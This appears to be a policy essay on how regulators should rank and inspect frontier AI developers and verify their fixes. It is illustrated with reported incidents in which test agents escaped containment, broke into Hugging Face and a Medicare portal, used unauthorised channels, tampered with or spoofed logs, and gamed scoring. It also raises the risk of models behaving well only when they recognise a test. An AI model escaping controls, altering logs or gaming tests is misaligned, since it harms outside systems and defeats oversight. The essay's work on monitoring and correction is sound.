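The simplest way for a developer to game this indicator is to avoid testing its models for dangerous capabilities. Ball and Ramakrishnan warn that if discovering a dangerous capability triggers regulation, developers have a reason not to investigate their models or disclose what they find. A regulator can reverse that incentive by assuming that a model has a dangerous capability until the developer has properly tested for it. This is hard on a developer that cannot afford the tests, so the regulator may have to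 run some of them itself.

Capability results also go out of date faster than any other indicator except internal use. Each result applies to one model with one set of tools and one limit on computing time, and the same model may score higher next week with better software around it. Testing models one at a time can also miss the danger of using them together. Ball and Ramakrishnan imagine a developer with one model that acts skilfully on its own but knows nothing about biological weapons, and a weaker model that knows about them. Each might pass its own test even though the two together would be dangerous.

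### Revenue and internal use

Revenue measures a company's resources and reach. Accountants already check it, so it is hard to fake and easy for outsiders to verify. A company could try to split itself into smaller firms, but the state laws add up the revenue of affiliates, and the split would be easy to notice in such a small industry.

The drawback of using revenue is that it arrives late. A laboratory with $5 billion from investors and nothing to sell is not a "large" developer under the state laws, however capable its models are. A company whose revenue passes $500 million in February does not become a large developer until the following January. Ball and Ramakrishnan's sample clause could cover both, because it applies to any developer that spent more than $1 billion on general AI research last year or plans to do so this year. Companies can probably relabel such spending more easily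 than revenue. Both figures help to estimate how many people a failure could affect, though they do not measure how careful a company is.

A model can be dangerous in internal use before the public has heard of it. Staff may use it for months to write code, run experiments or monitor other models, and a fault can spread into all of that work. Under the state laws, a developer must publish a report on a new model only when it makes the model available to others. So large developers must also send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, normally every three months. California lets the developer specify a different reasonable schedule, while in New York the state's office must agree to it. In Europe, models that a company never releases may still fall under the AI Act, according to *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026).

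A developer can make internal use look smaller by calling it testing, or by reporting how many employees use a model but not what the model is allowed to do. Examiners should ask what the model can do without a person's approval, such as changing the company's security software or starting a training run, and check the answer against computer logs. These permissions can change in a day, so a quarterly summary can quickly go out of date.

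### Security, incidents and reporting

Security depends more on the company than on any one model. A thief might steal a model's weights (the numbers it learns in training), or an employee might sabotage the systems that restrain it. A written policy is weak evidence of security, as the FTC learned from Facebook's privacy assessments. Hiring people to try to break in gives better evidence. The results stay valid longer than those of capability tests, though a new data centre or a more skilful attacker can make them out of date. When ranking developers, the regulator should weigh weak security by what there is to steal, since poor security around a model that anyone can already download adds little risk.

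Narrow legal definitions limit the usefulness of incident records, the most obvious replacement for injury records. Under all three state laws, unauthorised access to model weights is a "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or bodily injury. A developer whose most powerful model was stolen would apparently have no duty to report the theft if nobody was hurt. The public will learn even less, because the states' yearly summaries will be anonymised.

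Counting incidents also penalises developers that look for them. A company with good monitoring may report ten cases of a model evading its controls, while a company with no monitoring may report zero. The NRC dealt with a similar problem when it stopped moving a reactor to closer scrutiny for a White finding that the operator had identified itself. An AI regulator could collect reports of near misses, which are far more common than disasters, and hold them against a developer only if the developer hid or ignored them.

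The quality of a developer's reports is some evidence of how well it is managed. *The Path for Federal Frontier AI Governance*, by ARI, an advocacy group that wants binding federal rules, claims that all three leading developers have weakened or sidestepped their safety promises over the past two years. Outsiders can now follow such changes more easily, because SB 53 requires large developers to publish any material change to their frameworks, and the reason for it, within 30 days. A weakened commitment is a reason to ask what replaced it, though it doesn't prove greater danger, since the original may have been impractical.

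A badly run company can still produce a good report if it has good writers. Examiners can test for this by picking ten claims from a report at random and asking for the evidence behind each. They can also ask who is responsible for each risk. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice*, published on 28 October 2026, interprets the part of the EU's voluntary code that requires companies to assign four tasks: overseeing risk, owning it, supporting and monitoring its management, and providing assurance that the management works. If the person named as owner of a risk cannot explain it to an examiner, the regulator learns more from that than from a longer report.

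### Regulating models or companies

Most of these indicators describe either a model or a company, and people disagree about which the law should regulate. Ball and Ramakrishnan argue for companies, comparing AI with medicines and banking. A medicine on a pharmacy shelf rarely becomes more dangerous because of what its maker does later, so it makes sense to approve medicines one at a time. A bank can make a safe product risky overnight through a failure in its own processes, so regulators supervise the bank. AI developers are more like banks in this respect, because they keep changing their models, connecting them to new tools and defending them against new attacks.

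They also point out that a law that applies to each "new model" has to define one, which is difficult in practice because developers build new systems by adjusting and combining old ones. If a company must instead report regularly on everything it trains, stores or offers, nobody needs to decide what counts as a new model.

The best argument for regulating models rather than companies is that a small company might build a very dangerous model. Ball and Ramakrishnan accept that company-based rules may be inadequate in that case, and admit that they have no very good answer. But they argue that the largest developers would still pose distinctive risks and need their own rules. California's legislature similarly wrote in SB 53 that smaller companies may pose catastrophic risks in the future, and that it may then need to pass another law.

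Existing laws mix the two approaches. The US state laws use revenue to pick out large companies, but a company's safety framework has to cover only its models above 10²⁶ operations. The awkward result is that if a covered company builds another model like o1-mini, its framework can leave that model out. SB 53 encourages developers to report incidents involving smaller models but does not require it. The EU starts with models instead of companies. Its law classifies models, and its code covers how the company manages risk.

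Some proposals focus more on companies. An article in Lawfare describes a self-regulatory organisation whose rules would bind every frontier developer, an idea under consideration in the US executive branch. *Dedicated continuous supervision of AI companies* proposes permanent supervisors with wide discretion, much like those who oversee large banks.

Examiners' time is better divided by company, because the same security team and managers are responsible for all of a company's models. Its models, internal uses and releases are more useful for deciding when to inspect and what to examine first. A regulator that ranked only models could examine five from one company in a year without noticing that all five depended on the same weak security.

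### Two developers

Consider two invented developers with equally capable models. Examiners know developer A well and put its chance of a severe incident at 2% a year. Developer B publishes little. It is probably very careful, with a yearly chance of 0.2%, but the examiners see a 15% chance that its safeguards exist mainly on paper, in which case the figure is 10%. B's average risk is

0.85 × 0.2% + 0.15 × 10% = 1.67%

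A ranks first by average risk, but B should be inspected first if an inspection there is expected to reduce risk more. The examiners already know A's faults, and the remaining ones are hard to fix, so suppose an inspection would cut A's risk by a tenth, or 0.2 percentage points. An inspection of B would halve its risk from 10% to 5% if the risk is high, and achieve almost nothing if it is low. The expected reduction at B is 0.15 × 5 = 0.75 points, so B should come first. If an inspection would also halve A's risk, it would reduce that risk by 1 point, and A should come first.

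Some people would rank by the worst case instead, because a severe incident may be irreversible and nobody can be sure of the 15%.

| Ranking rule | Developer A | Developer B | First |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average risk | 2% | 1.67% | A |
| Risk averted, if an inspection cuts A's risk by a tenth | 0.2 points | 0.75 points | B |
| Risk averted, if an inspection halves A's risk | 1 point | 0.75 points | A |
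| Worst case | 2% | 10% | B |

The worst-case rule always favours B because it ignores how likely the worst case is. If the chance that B is dangerous were one in 1,000, B would still come first, although inspecting it would avert only 0.005 points on average. The rule tends to rank highest the companies that examiners know least about. That gives secretive developers a reason to disclose more, but it also sends examiners to every new developer.

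A quick check of B before choosing which company to inspect is often better than choosing without one. Suppose an inspection would halve the risk at A or at a dangerous B, and the regulator has time for only one inspection. Without a check, it inspects A and averts 1 point. If a check reveals whether B is dangerous, the regulator inspects B 15% of the time and averts 5 points, and otherwise inspects A and averts 1, for an average of 1.6 points. The average is still about 1.4 if the check misses a dangerous B one time in five and wrongly flags a careful B one time in ten. There are so few AI developers that a regulator can quickly check each one every year before deciding which to inspect in depth.

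The example treats every severe incident as equally bad. If an incident at A would probably do twice as much damage, the regulator should double A's figures.

### False precision

The obvious objection is that officials would have to invent these numbers in real cases too, since nobody has watched 100 developers like B and found that 15 of them were dangerous. Once an official records 15%, colleagues may treat the gap between 1.67% and 2% as a fact, and a company that learns its figure is 0.2% may advertise it as proof of safety.

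But a regulator that inspects A first has already made a judgement about B, and without numbers nobody can see what it was. Officials can also use the numbers to tell which disagreements affect the ranking. If an inspection cuts A's risk by a tenth, B comes first whenever the chance that it is dangerous exceeds 4%, because 4% of 5 points is 0.2 points, the same as the cut in A's risk. Officials who think the chance is 10% and officials who think it is 30% would both inspect B first, so they don't need to settle their disagreement. If an inspection halves A's risk, the break-even point is 20%. That is too close to 15% for anyone to be confident about the order, so the regulator should treat the two as tied and make the quick check.

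Waiting for better data would not help much. Even if B stays the same company and has no severe incident for ten years, the chance that it is dangerous falls only from 15% to about 6%, which is still above 4%.

The objection is stronger against the other estimate, the share of the risk that an inspection removes. In the example, the ranking depends on whether that share is a tenth or a half. OSHA's lottery, with more than 16,000 entries, left even the average effect of a visit uncertain. Ten developers will never provide comparable evidence, so the estimate will remain a judgement.

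Regulators can at least find out which officials have good judgement. Before each inspection, officials could write down the chance that hired intruders will reach the model weights, or that a randomly chosen claim in the company's report will have no evidence behind it. Ten such questions at each of ten developers would produce 100 forecasts a year that can be checked against what happened. If the events an official calls 20% likely happen half the time, the regulator should give that official's other estimates less weight. Skill at predicting break-ins may not carry over to predicting catastrophes, so the regulator should record a range for each risk and rank developers only where the order holds across most of that range.

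## Verifying corrective measures at AI developers

When examiners find a fault at an AI developer, someone needs the power to order a correction and enough access to check it. As of December 2026, the European Commission has both by law, but is known to have used only the mildest of its powers. Elsewhere, developers themselves have mostly decided what to correct and reported the results.

### Binding orders and promises

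The Commission's AI Office has enforced the EU's rules for general-purpose AI models since 2 August 2026. Four articles of the AI Act set out what it can do:

- Under Article 91, it can demand documents and information.
- Under Article 92, it can evaluate a model itself, for example if a developer's answers are insufficient.
- Under Article 93, it can require a developer to correct a fault. It can also make a developer's own commitments binding.
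- Under Article 101, it can impose fines.

Mondaq explains the first two powers, and Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) lists corrective steps and fines among the other powers. In extreme cases the Commission can restrict, withdraw or recall a model, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

A developer with inadequate safeguards can be fined up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*). The maximum is €600 million for a company with a turnover of €20 billion. For a company with a turnover of €100 million, it is €15 million, or 15% of turnover, so the maximum fine can be a much greater burden on a small developer relative to its size.

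The office gained 38 staff for this work and can interview a company's employees during an investigation, according to KIRO 7's *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*. The office has also opened a confidential channel for whistleblowers.

So far, the office has mainly asked questions. After its first requests for information in late August, it sent more questions to OpenAI and Anthropic on 6 November, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). It asked how many incidents their models had caused, which models were involved and which incidents happened in Europe. Henna Virkkunen, the responsible commissioner, said the companies had reported incidents, as the law requires, but that the Commission had learned of some from the press and lacked an overall view. She said formal investigations could be the next step.

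The law's reach is also in dispute. Some lawyers think the AI Act covers only models already on the market, but many of this year's incidents happened during testing. A Commission official told reporters that the office will not apply the rules to testing itself, but will apply them if a model gets out of its test environment and affects the EU market (Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI*). Under that reading, the office might not be able to order a developer to repair a weak test environment until a model had escaped from it and affected the EU market.

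The other limit is access to models, which in May still depended on companies offering them to the Commission. OpenAI had offered one, but the Commission had not gained access to Anthropic's Mythos model after four or five meetings with the company, according to The Decoder's *The EU wants to regulate AI*. etailment reports that the Commission has since gained the power to evaluate models and is building its own secure test environments.

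In the United States, Illinois's yearly independent audits do not start until 2028. The federal government reviews models before release, but the process is voluntary and its details are unpublished, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). The White House accord of September 2026 is also voluntary. Anthropic and OpenAI have pledged to embed outside evaluators in their companies.

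| Arrangement | Can anyone compel the developer? | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | Yes, with fines and withdrawal from the market | In force, with developers' answers under review |
| Illinois audits | Yes, to undergo a yearly audit | Start in 2028 |
| Australia's planned regulator | Yes, if parliament passes the law | Bill due in 2027 |
| US federal review | No | Running, details unpublished |
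| White House accord | No | Voluntary |
| Embedded evaluators | No | Pledged by two companies |

A developer's voluntary promise of access can produce better evidence than a legal power that nobody uses. An evaluator who works at the developer every day may notice more than an official in Brussels who reads its answers. But the developer can end the arrangement if it dislikes the findings, unless a law or contract protects the evaluator.

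### OpenAI after the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped a closed test environment, reached the internet and broke into systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI was measuring how well the models could attack software and had switched off some of the safeguards it uses for customers.

OpenAI had missed several warnings. In its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026), OpenAI dates them:

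| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent (a model that acts through software tools) using an unauthorised message board, and saw agents reach the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A security alarm led staff to a test in progress, and they advised that it need not stop |
| 5 and 6 July | After an outage, staff closed the route they had found |
| 7 July | Tests resumed |
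| 8 July | Agents were on the internet again by another route |
| 16 July | Hugging Face disclosed a break-in |
| 20 July | OpenAI connected the break-in to its own tests |

The corrective measure taken in early July failed within days. Staff had closed one route, much as the stamping shop might guard press 4 and leave press 5 unguarded. The managers who handled the repair did not know the significance of what the internal team had seen in May.

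OpenAI acknowledged in its first account, *Hugging Face model evaluation security incident*, that Hugging Face's staff detected and stopped the break-in on their own systems. Hugging Face was therefore an independent source of evidence about the harm it suffered.

OpenAI published its corrective measures on 26 August, in the technical report and in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026). Some would work well as orders. Software must now monitor the written reasoning of any model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol whenever the model uses tools in a test or in reinforcement learning. If the software raises a severe alert, staff are expected to pause the work unless they confirm within 30 minutes that the alert is false. An inspector could check both rules because each has a clear scope and result.

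Many of the other measures have no completion date. OpenAI wrote that it "is developing" tools to halt tests across the company and "is implementing" more isolated environments. Readers can mistake such plans for finished work. CyberScoop reported that unresolved problems will automatically pause the work, but OpenAI described automatic shutdown as a goal and for now relies on staff to stop the work.

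OpenAI says that an internal group of safety leaders and a committee of its foundation's board reviewed the measures. The security firm CrowdStrike helped validate what had happened. The best-known outside check, *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), also covered the incident rather than the measures. It examined how the models had behaved. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which tests AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. They spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices and, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, were not paid.

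OpenAI also influenced the investigation's scope. Greenblatt's summary (2026) gives 7 to 13 July as the period OpenAI defined for the incident, while the online version of the report by Wijk and colleagues lists 26 June to 13 July. Neither period includes the warnings in May or the days after 13 July, when agents were still attacking OpenAI's own network. The investigators did say that OpenAI had removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they noted otherwise.

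One reader of *Brief independent investigation* on the forum LessWrong called the terms of access extremely restrictive and wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have. METR has called for inquiries that would also cover whether a developer's planned measures reliably address the root causes. It acknowledges that a full inquiry could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

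The pause in training was the strongest interim protection. OpenAI paused some training for two weeks and held back its largest training run for longer. In a post on 18 August, it said it had also stopped its most advanced models from running code or using internet-connected tools in its research clusters, then examined each workload before letting it resume.

On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that the large run was still on hold while it gathered "more evidence of alignment before proceeding". It restarted the run two days later under new safety and security requirements, according to its *Path to Astra*. The evidence may have been almost complete by the 26th. But OpenAI had set the requirements itself and stood to gain from an early restart, and outsiders had to rely on its judgement that it had met them.

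The published report describes what happened in much more detail than the repairs. It gives the times of some events to the minute and acknowledges that staff missed early signals. Even so, 15 state attorneys general had written to the company in August asking for more details, CyberScoop reports.

### The breach of Australia's Medicare portal

OpenAI found another incident while reviewing old tests. On 19 June, Australian time, an agent assigned to research medical spending had broken into a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI's security team had recorded the breach by 12 August and wrote to Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare, on 10 September. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the events from almost 100 pages of government emails and messages.

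The notice came 83 days after the breach and at least 29 days after OpenAI knew of it. It went to a public inbox for security tips, where staff saw it the next afternoon. They confirmed the weakness and took the portal offline on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard on 19 September.

At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company had waited because it wanted to understand the facts first. He agreed that the breach might never have become known without the company's email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry*.

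*OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that Kwon promised OpenAI would notify affected parties immediately and keep them informed, review its agents' tests back to November 2025 and monitor training more closely.

A requirement to give notice "immediately" is hard to enforce because a company can argue about when it knew enough to send one. An earlier commitment was easier to check because it set specific deadlines. In September, an Australian official cited news reports that OpenAI would publish incidents within six business days if they were ready for disclosure, and within 12 if they needed a minor investigation. But OpenAI would decide when an incident was ready, so an order should count the deadline from when an employee or a monitoring system first records the incident.

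Services Australia did the most useful outside check by searching the portal's logs to see whether the agent had done more than OpenAI had reported. OpenAI does not control those logs, so the search tested its account independently. The search could not show whether OpenAI had improved its monitoring of new models.

The government also commissioned a rapid review and in November accepted all 18 of its recommendations. According to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, the government plans a regulator that can penalise developers for refusing independent checks or failing to report incidents quickly. It published the recommendations but not the full review, and the prime minister suggested this was for national security reasons.

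The agent had not broken any current Australian law, and companies that report promptly are expected to get some protection from penalties (HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*). That protection matters in cases like this one, which OpenAI found by searching its old tests.

A developer's statement that it found no problems is harder to judge. Anthropic told the Australian hearing that it had found no cases involving the country's government websites. Regulators can assess that statement only if they know how many tests Anthropic searched, how far back it went and what it looked for.

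In July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during tests. According to Axios, someone had accidentally given the models internet access, so they had not escaped from a closed environment. That fault is easier to correct and check than OpenAI's, because an inspector can test whether a connection is open, but nobody can list every route that a capable model might find.

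### Why these corrections are hard to verify

A fix may cover only the cases that led to it. OpenAI reports that its current monitoring would have raised an alert more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. But for its review, OpenAI had used hindsight from the investigation to make the monitor better at detecting the kinds of behaviour involved. If the current monitor includes those changes, the result partly measures how well it detects cases its designers had already seen.

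OpenAI also found that its models' tendency to attack outside systems in the same kind of test can fall more than 100-fold when they run with the instructions and software that customers get. But the risk also depends on the number of agents. Suppose the share of agents that attack outside systems fell from 20% to 0.2%. In a test with 1,200 agents, roughly the number that used the message board in July, there would still be a 91% chance that at least one would attack, and one may be enough if agents can communicate.

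To be 95% confident that attacks occur in fewer than 0.2% of runs, examiners would need about 1,500 runs without an attack. AI developers are easier to check than factories in this respect, because a computer can repeat a test thousands of times, while a labour inspectorate could never visit one press 1,500 times.

The test may not resemble ordinary use. In July, some agents had reasoned about how they would be scored and kept attacking Hugging Face because they wrongly believed they needed more than the correct answer. A model that can reason about its examiner might also behave well only when it recognises a test. The July incident does not show models doing that, but such behaviour could greatly distort test results. If a model misbehaves in 2% of ordinary tasks, but recognises 90% of tests and behaves perfectly in those, examiners would observe misbehaviour in only 0.2% of tests, a tenth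 of the true rate.

A developer may also replace the corrected model before anyone checks it. Employers inspected by OSHA took an average of 86 days from inspection to correct the hazards they did not fix at once. If a developer replaces its main model every 60 days, proof of correction that arrives after 86 days would describe a model no longer in use. At that rate, a yearly audit could examine one model and miss the next five.

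Much of the evidence that a developer has corrected a problem is confidential. The logs may contain trade secrets, customers' data or details that would help an attacker, so the public has to rely on people who have seen them.

| Difficulty | Evidence to ask for | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| The fix covers only known cases | Fresh test cases that the developer has not seen | Faults that the testers did not imagine |
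| The model recognises tests | Logs of ordinary work, drawn at random | Anything the logs leave out or a model has altered |
| The developer prepares for a visit | Unannounced access to staff and systems | Work that the examiners do not know exists |
| The model is soon replaced | A re-check after each major change | Many small changes that add up |
| The evidence is confidential | Private interviews and reading on the premises | What staff do not know or are afraid to tell |

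Before examiners use fresh test cases on the new model, they should try them on the faulty one. If the faulty model passes, the cases cannot detect the fault, and a pass by the new model is weak evidence that the fault has been fixed. OpenAI isolated the weights of the model that drove the July break-in but did not announce that it had deleted them, so this comparison may be possible. Developers ordinarily retire old models, which would destroy this evidence unless an order required them to keep the models.

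Logs are useful only if the models cannot change them. Greenblatt reports that the agents in July tried to tamper with logs, and noze reports that 7% of the transcripts the investigators examined were spoofed. A developer should therefore send its records directly to a system that the models cannot reach. Examiners can also compare these records with records outside the company, as Services Australia did.

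Interviews could have helped in June, when members of one OpenAI team already knew about the message board and the unauthorised internet access. An examiner who asked them what had worried them that month might have learned more from their answers than from a policy document. But the team had not understood how serious the problem was, and the examiner might not have either.

### A sample order

Suppose a regulator finds a similar fault at an invented developer whose newest model is called M4. The regulator might write this order on 10 March:

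| Part | Wording |
|---|---|
| Fault | From 3 to 9 March, models under test reached the internet from 12 environments that should have been closed. Staff received an alert on 3 March and let the tests continue. |
| Scope | All training, testing and internal use in which M4, or any later model at least as capable, can run code. |
| Required results | (1) No model can reach the internet from a closed environment, even if it takes control of one service there. (2) Staff stop the work within 30 minutes of a severe alert unless they have shown that it is false. |
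| Interim protection | All work in scope stops today. A workload may restart when the regulator has confirmed both results for it. |
| Deadlines | Result 2 by 24 March, and result 1 by 30 April. |
| Evidence due | By 17 March, a full list of workloads in scope, all logs since 1 January and the name of the manager responsible for each result. The developer keeps an unchanged copy of M4. |
| Later changes | The developer gives ten working days' notice before it uses a more capable model or connects a new service to a closed environment. |

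Like the order for the press, this order specifies the required results and lets the developer choose the method. It also covers later models, so the developer cannot satisfy it by retiring M4.

The regulator would then verify the correction in six steps:

1. Examiners compare the list of workloads with the developer's records of total computing use. A large gap suggests that the list is incomplete.
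2. Software tests every closed environment for known routes out. Specialists whom the regulator has chosen also try to break out of 60 environments, drawn at random.
3. The specialists run fresh test cases on M4 and on the model that will replace it, with the developer's new protections in place only for the second.
4. Examiners set off 20 realistic alerts over two months, including at night and at weekends, without warning the staff who respond.
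5. They interview ten people in private, some of whom they pick at random from the teams that run tests.
6. They repeat steps 2 to 4 after each major change and close the order after two clean rounds, at least one of them on a newer model.

As with closed orders, the 60 break-in attempts are usually enough to detect a 5% failure rate. If staff would miss one alert in ten, a test with 20 alerts has an 88% chance of revealing at least one miss. When a check fails, the order stays open and work stops wherever the fault could recur.

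The plan has gaps. The specialists may be less inventive than the next model, and staff may become more careful for two months once they learn that alerts could be staged. A developer could also run work on rented computers that do not appear in its own records. The regulator can ask the largest suppliers of computing power about such rentals, but it may miss a small supplier.

When the regulator closes a corrective order, it should publish the fault, the deadlines, the kinds of test and the results. It can withhold the logs and the specialists' methods.

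### Objections from developers

Outside access can create a security risk. Someone who stole an examiner's password could get the same access as the examiner, and a test environment in Brussels would give attackers another target. When OpenAI offered the Commission a model in May, journalists asked how officials would protect it. A Commission spokesperson promised precautions but gave no specifics, according to The Decoder.

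This is a good reason to limit how examiners work, but not a strong one for keeping them out. In most cases they can work on the developer's premises and take away only their conclusions, as the METR and Redwood investigators did. They need to choose which logs and systems to examine, but seldom need a copy of the model. The regulator should also have outsiders test its own security before it asks a developer for sensitive material.

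Cost is a weaker objection for the largest companies, although OpenAI did spend heavily after July. Experts put the computing costs of its investigation at $4 million to $15 million, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). Information Age reports that by October the company was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing old records for other incidents.

But most of that money went on finding and repairing faults, which a careful developer would have to do anyway. Verification costs much less. Ten examiners working on the sample order for 40 days at $1,500 a day each would cost $600,000, a little more than one day of OpenAI's review. The developer would also pay for computing time and staff. These costs could be a serious burden for a small developer, so the regulator might do more of the testing itself.

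Developers have a stronger argument about delay. A company that pauses can lose its lead over competitors, including those in countries with no such rules. An order that covers every use of a model also stops safety research on it. OpenAI reported that its new standards had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research".

The regulator can reduce the delay by letting workloads restart one at a time, as OpenAI did, starting with those that use weaker models or have no connection to other systems. It can also set itself deadlines. For example, if examiners have not answered within ten working days, the developer might restart low-risk work while the most dangerous work stays stopped. A short check before the restart could cover containment and alerts, and the longer inquiry into causes could continue afterwards.

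A costly delay also gives a developer a stronger reason to restart without permission. Suppose waiting costs it €150 million and the maximum fine is €600 million. By the earlier formula, the chance of detection must exceed 25% to deter a developer that weighs only money. Examiners with access to logs of computing use would probably notice a large training run within days, but examiners who rely on the developer's quarterly letter might not.

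Some developers may argue that officials lack the skill to question their engineers' decisions. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, raised a similar concern about the government's plans, asking "Where are those people in the plan?" (Information Age). Regulators can hire specialists for particular tests, but someone on staff must understand the results well enough to reject a bad correction. A regulator with few experts can still check whether the developer met its deadlines, answered staged alerts and listed all its work.
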